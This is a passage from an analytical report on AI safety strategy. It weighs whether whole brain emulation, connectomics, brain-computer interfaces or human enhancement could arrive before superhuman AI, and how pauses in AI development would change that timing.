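They also thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation. A model of a neuron would help engineers build a mind more than a transistor does, even though both are only components, because neurons evolved to produce intelligence and the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Engineers could also copy the simpler parts of a brain long before they could copy all of it.

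The group's best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technologies behind emulation. The deciding reason was that faster work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and an earlier arrival seemed to make a good outcome less likely, other things being equal.

The workshop's report admitted "many shortcomings" in how it collected these opinions. People who attend a workshop run by an AI safety group are also likely to be more worried about AI than other experts. The advice also assumes that emulation research affects when superintelligence arrives. That was plausible in 2011, when nobody knew which route would work, but less so if de novo AI arrives around 2035 whatever neuroscientists do. The institute gave the same advice about de novo AI, which companies have since sped up greatly.

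### The Foresight workshops

Forecasts that AI would arrive sooner revived the idea of developing brain emulation first. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports early-stage technologies, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss whether they could make emulation arrive much sooner. The strategy required that AI not arrive extremely soon, that a concerted effort be able to speed up emulation significantly, and that the effort not create other dangers.

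A second workshop, held in Berkeley, California, drew about sixty people. Its stated aim was a "re-ordering" of technologies. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) gives the participants' estimates for several ways of using neuroscience to make AI safer.

| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation of a human brain | $2–4 billion | 10 years |
| Low-fidelity emulation of a human | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
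| Low-fidelity emulation of a mouse | Over $20 million | 4 years |
| Neural interface that enhances intelligence | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| Gene editing in adults | Over $100 million | 5–8 years until feasible |
| Gene editing in embryos | $10–100 million | Under 5 years until birth |

Low-fidelity emulation would skip most of the mapping. Researchers would record an animal's behaviour and brain activity on a huge scale and train a neural network to reproduce them. One group at the 2023 workshop proposed a project, costing about $10 million, to film a mouse for its whole life, build a virtual twin from the recordings and check the twin against the mouse's connectome.

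This approach is attractive because it could be faster, but it loses much of the safety case for emulation. A network trained to reproduce what a person did is more like the chatbot trained on somebody's letters than a copy of their brain. The Berkeley participants themselves noted that it would be difficult to cover all the relevant behaviour and to make such a model reliable in situations unlike those in its training data. Helping to control superhuman AI would be one of those situations.

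Participants called the dates ballpark estimates and did not all agree on them. The group that discussed low-fidelity emulation said a comprehensive model of a human could take up to 20 years, nearly three times the figure in the summary. The ten-year estimate for a detailed emulation, counted from 2024, gives 2034, three decades before Sandberg's median. Some of this optimism came from new imaging methods. Logan Collins of Washington University proposed swelling brain tissue and scanning it with intense X-rays from a particle accelerator. He thought this could image a whole human brain in about a year, but said that tracing the neurons might need better contrast and more time.

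Other speakers gave reasons to expect delays. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University pointed out that most plans ignore glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Barry Bentley reported that synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons that are active together, so much of the signalling may take routes that a wiring map doesn't show. Jacob Cannell said that companies looking for workers would pay for emulation only if it cost no more than AI that does the same work.

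Some of the doubts were about safety. The AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five, and wanted emulation researchers to keep their technical insights confidential. The 2023 report warns that understanding the core of human thought might speed up AI. Rao lists a similar problem with enhancing people, who could use their extra intelligence to build unsafe AI faster.

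So far nobody has put much money into changing the order. The three winning projects in 2023 received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000. In 2024 Foresight proposed a $20 million programme of grants and prizes and announced a $1 million prize for a low-fidelity mouse emulation. Even $20 million is at most 2% of what participants thought a human emulation would cost, so we can learn little from these efforts about how far serious funding could move the date.

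### Partial brain emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a recent essay, uses coupling to argue against nearly all research aimed at emulation. Its author would welcome a true emulation, because an uploaded person who could improve their own mind might prevent an AI catastrophe. But the author expects scientists to understand the brain piece by piece, over many years. Long before they can run a whole person, they will be able to make partial emulations, such as a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron, and AI developers will use these in their own systems. The author writes that solving almost every problem on the way to emulation would be great, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be "quite bad".

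Suppose a careful team emulates a mouse brain as a first step. The emulated mouse is harmless, but somebody else copies its cortex, enlarges the copy many times and trains it on useful tasks with ordinary machine-learning methods. The result might be very capable, and it would have no particular reason to share human values. If a mouse's cortex weren't good enough, a monkey's or a chimpanzee's might be. Testing on animals first is normally a sensible precaution, but here each new species gives AI developers something better to work with.

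Emulation researchers might do some of this themselves if they used machine learning to fill in what they couldn't measure, since such training can make a model more useful without making it more human. The author imagines an emulation that matches a person for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges because it doesn't learn by the same rules as a human brain.

The researchers could try to leave out the dangerous parts, for example by copying only the brain's fast electrical activity and not the slower changes that let it learn. Such a model would be less useful to AI developers, but also to everyone else, because it couldn't form new long-term memories. The author thinks a person who lasts one minute would be about as useful as a language model. Alternatively, a single closed project could publish nothing until it has a complete emulation. The author doubts that such a large, long project could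 avoid leaks, since people change jobs. Even the news that a method works would help imitators.

The evidence for all this is thin. The author, who admits to being far from an expert in neuroscience, has the impression that few ideas have passed from brain research to AI so far, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has emulated. That may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because ideas would start passing to AI only once emulation had made serious progress.

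According to the essay, a company called Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". *Digital minds in 2025*, a review of that year's work on the possible minds of AI systems, reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. These projects weaken the case against emulation research, because if one of them finds the brain's learning methods anyway, an emulation project would have little left to reveal that is dangerous. The essay's author concedes that it could then be worth racing to complete an emulation before anyone turned the discovery into dangerous AI.

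### Connectomics as an exception

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended research that maps the connections between neurons in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). The discussion under the essay includes a detailed version of the case for this research.

The argument starts from a difference between two parts of the brain. The cortex seems to learn in much the same way throughout, so researchers can study it in small samples, and they have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A map of the whole brain would add little to this work. It would also show the connections at only a single moment, which might reveal what an animal knows but not how it works out something new.

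People's innate drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, including many in a brain region called the hypothalamus. One group may track loneliness, for example. Researchers describe about ten of these groups in detail each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map of the whole brain would help researchers decide which groups to study first.

If scientists knew what makes people care about one another, AI developers might be able to build similar motives into AI. Companies don't need this knowledge to make their systems more capable, so they are unlikely to discover it on their own. Research on this question is therefore a better use of funding than research that would happen anyway.

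The case for connectomics also includes the argument that AI developers could do little with a stolen brain map unless they knew how the brain's algorithms worked. Even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the machine, and copying a brain without understanding it would be similarly impractical. If that is true, it also weakens the case for whole-brain emulation, which is attractive partly because it might not require such understanding.

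The essay's author has some sympathy for this case and argues mainly against projects that aim for a complete emulation. But the author doubts that research on drives can be both safe and sufficient. To know what a very intelligent mind will end up wanting, scientists may need to understand how it thinks, which is the dangerous knowledge they were trying to avoid. Publishing a connectome would also make partial emulations easier to build. Many AI safety researchers have accepted a small speed-up in AI in the hope of a large gain in safety. The author thinks the results have been bad, and that the work's funders couldn't tell in advance that they would be.

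This record is a good reason to be suspicious of the next such offer, but it can't show that every offer is bad. Mapping seems to be one of the safer kinds of research, because it adds least to what AI developers already know. But it may come too late, since its defender in the discussion hopes for a basic human connectome around 2040 or 2050, after most of the earlier AI dates. A mouse map could come much sooner and might be enough to identify the most important groups of neurons.

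### Whether leaks matter when AI is ahead

One participant in the discussion objects that a leak from an emulation laboratory might not matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without copying brains. The participant argues that the companies will build advanced AI anyway unless governments ban it, and that if governments do ban it, nobody will be allowed to use what leaks.

Supporters of emulation hope that an uploaded person could get ahead of AI, which assumes that human brains can do something important that AI can't. The author argues that a nearly complete emulation would put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could get at it. In the author's view, a ban wouldn't remove the problem, because small groups could still work on new ideas with little computing power, and such work is hard to detect. Brain research would give them new ideas.

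The first answer leaves out another reason for wanting an emulation. An uploaded person with no special abilities might still be easier to trust than an AI, and could help supervise one. The strategy memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, is sceptical of this reason too. It says that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI and will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

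On balance, coupling matters little if superhuman AI arrives when most recent forecasts suggest, because neuroscience would hardly affect the date and emulation would be decades behind anyway. Coupling matters far more if de novo AI stalls or governments halt it. Emulation could then plausibly come first, but AI developers would also be looking hard for a new approach, and a partial brain emulation might give them one. The danger of speeding up emulation is therefore greatest when emulation has the best chance of coming first.

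Neural interfaces have a weaker link to AI, because reading the brain's signals doesn't require knowing its learning algorithm. The essay's author would accept less secrecy about the brain in return for an interface that made people more intelligent, but doesn't see how such an interface would work. At the Berkeley workshop, Juan Benet of the technology company Protocol Labs predicted transformative interfaces within three decades. If he means the 2050s, these interfaces face the same problem as emulation.

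### How much delay is on offer

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown to gain an extra year or two. The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The table applies both delays to dates from earlier in the report. The emulation dates are for the first emulation, so mature merger would take longer.

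| Dates compared | Gap now | After a 2-year delay | After a 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: AI in 2029, mature merger in 2037 | 8 years | 6 years | None, with two years to spare |
| Kurzweil: AI in 2029, mature merger in 2045 | 16 years | 14 years | 6 years |
| AI in 2035, Schons's optimistic date for emulation | 14 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| AI in 2035, Sandberg's median for emulation | 29 years | 27 years | 19 years |

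Delaying superhuman AI by two years would give safety researchers time they badly need, but it would put merger first only if the two were otherwise going to arrive at nearly the same time. A ten-year delay would put merger first if the most optimistic date for merger is right. If one of the next most optimistic dates is right, the remaining gap would be small enough that faster research on merger might close it.

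These figures are based on the assumption that merger would arrive on the same date even if AI development were halted. But brain researchers increasingly rely on AI, for example to trace neurons, and Kurzweil himself expects superhuman AI to help build the brain link. Halting AI progress would remove some of that help. Governments could exempt narrow scientific tools, though they would have to decide which tools count as narrow.

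A halt would also make emulation research more valuable. The strategy memo roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. Nearly all of that reduction comes from a scenario in which a global moratorium on AI lasts until emulation is mature, and emulations then make the world much safer. The memo's author thinks neither is likely. The number deserves little weight, since the author calls the calculation very simple and, according to a note on the memo, Anthropic's Claude model wrote most of the appendices. The dependence on a moratorium is more convincing, because without one emulation would probably arrive after the danger it was supposed to reduce.

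### A halt long enough for human enhancement

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superhuman AI worldwide, and they hope that enhanced people could then work out how to make it safe. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also supports delaying AI for as long as possible and enhancing people in the meantime. It uses a 30-year pause as a rough illustration, and opposes shortening it to 28 years in exchange for an extra 0.1% chance of making AI safe within the first ten years.

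The length makes sense if enhancement means editing embryos. If scientists began in 2027 and the first enhanced children were born five years later, they would be eight when *Plan A* reached 2040. They would turn 25, about the age when people begin research careers, in 2057. Gene therapy for adults would avoid this wait, but by the Berkeley estimates it would take five to eight years to become feasible, and doctors could find out only after that whether it made anyone much cleverer.

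Nobody in the dispute thinks a halt could last forever. The essay's author hopes to gain a good deal of time through a treaty, professional norms and public disapproval. Today's AI requires huge data centres, which governments can find. Theoretical work requires only a few people and a modest computer, so the author would rely on making researchers ashamed to do it or afraid to share it.

The defender of connectomics in the same discussion considers this extremely unlikely to work. The defender says it is still legal everywhere to do basic research that might lead to cheap ways of enriching uranium or making plagues in a garage. The United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm, but the attempt was ineffective and unconstitutional. People have warned about AI since Alan Turing, but hardly anyone listened until superintelligence seemed close. Even now the public mostly worries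 about the kind of AI that companies are building. Researchers working on a different and perhaps more dangerous kind can present it as the safe alternative, and many sincerely believe it is.

These are strong objections to a halt that depends on stopping ideas. They are weaker against a limit on large data centres, which might be enough for as long as superhuman AI requires them. It is hard to say how long that would be, because each improvement in the theory reduces the computing power a dangerous system needs.

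Enhanced people may not improve the odds either. The same defender expects them to do better research both on making AI safe and on making it more powerful, which would leave the balance between the two roughly unchanged. The result would depend largely on who they were and what they chose to work on. If the halt were still in force, they could at least do the safety research first.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects to a long halt for a different reason. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone alive today would otherwise die eventually, and superintelligence might prevent that by curing disease and ageing. Counting only people who already exist, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to move quickly to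 human-level AI and then pause briefly.

A rough count of lives shows the scale of the trade-off. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 1.6 billion would die during a 26-year halt. If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the halt would save more of the world's eight billion people than it lost only if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 20 percentage points. Superintelligence would surely not prevent every death from the day it arrived, so the true threshold is lower. It is much lower still for anyone who also counts the people who would never be born if humanity died out.
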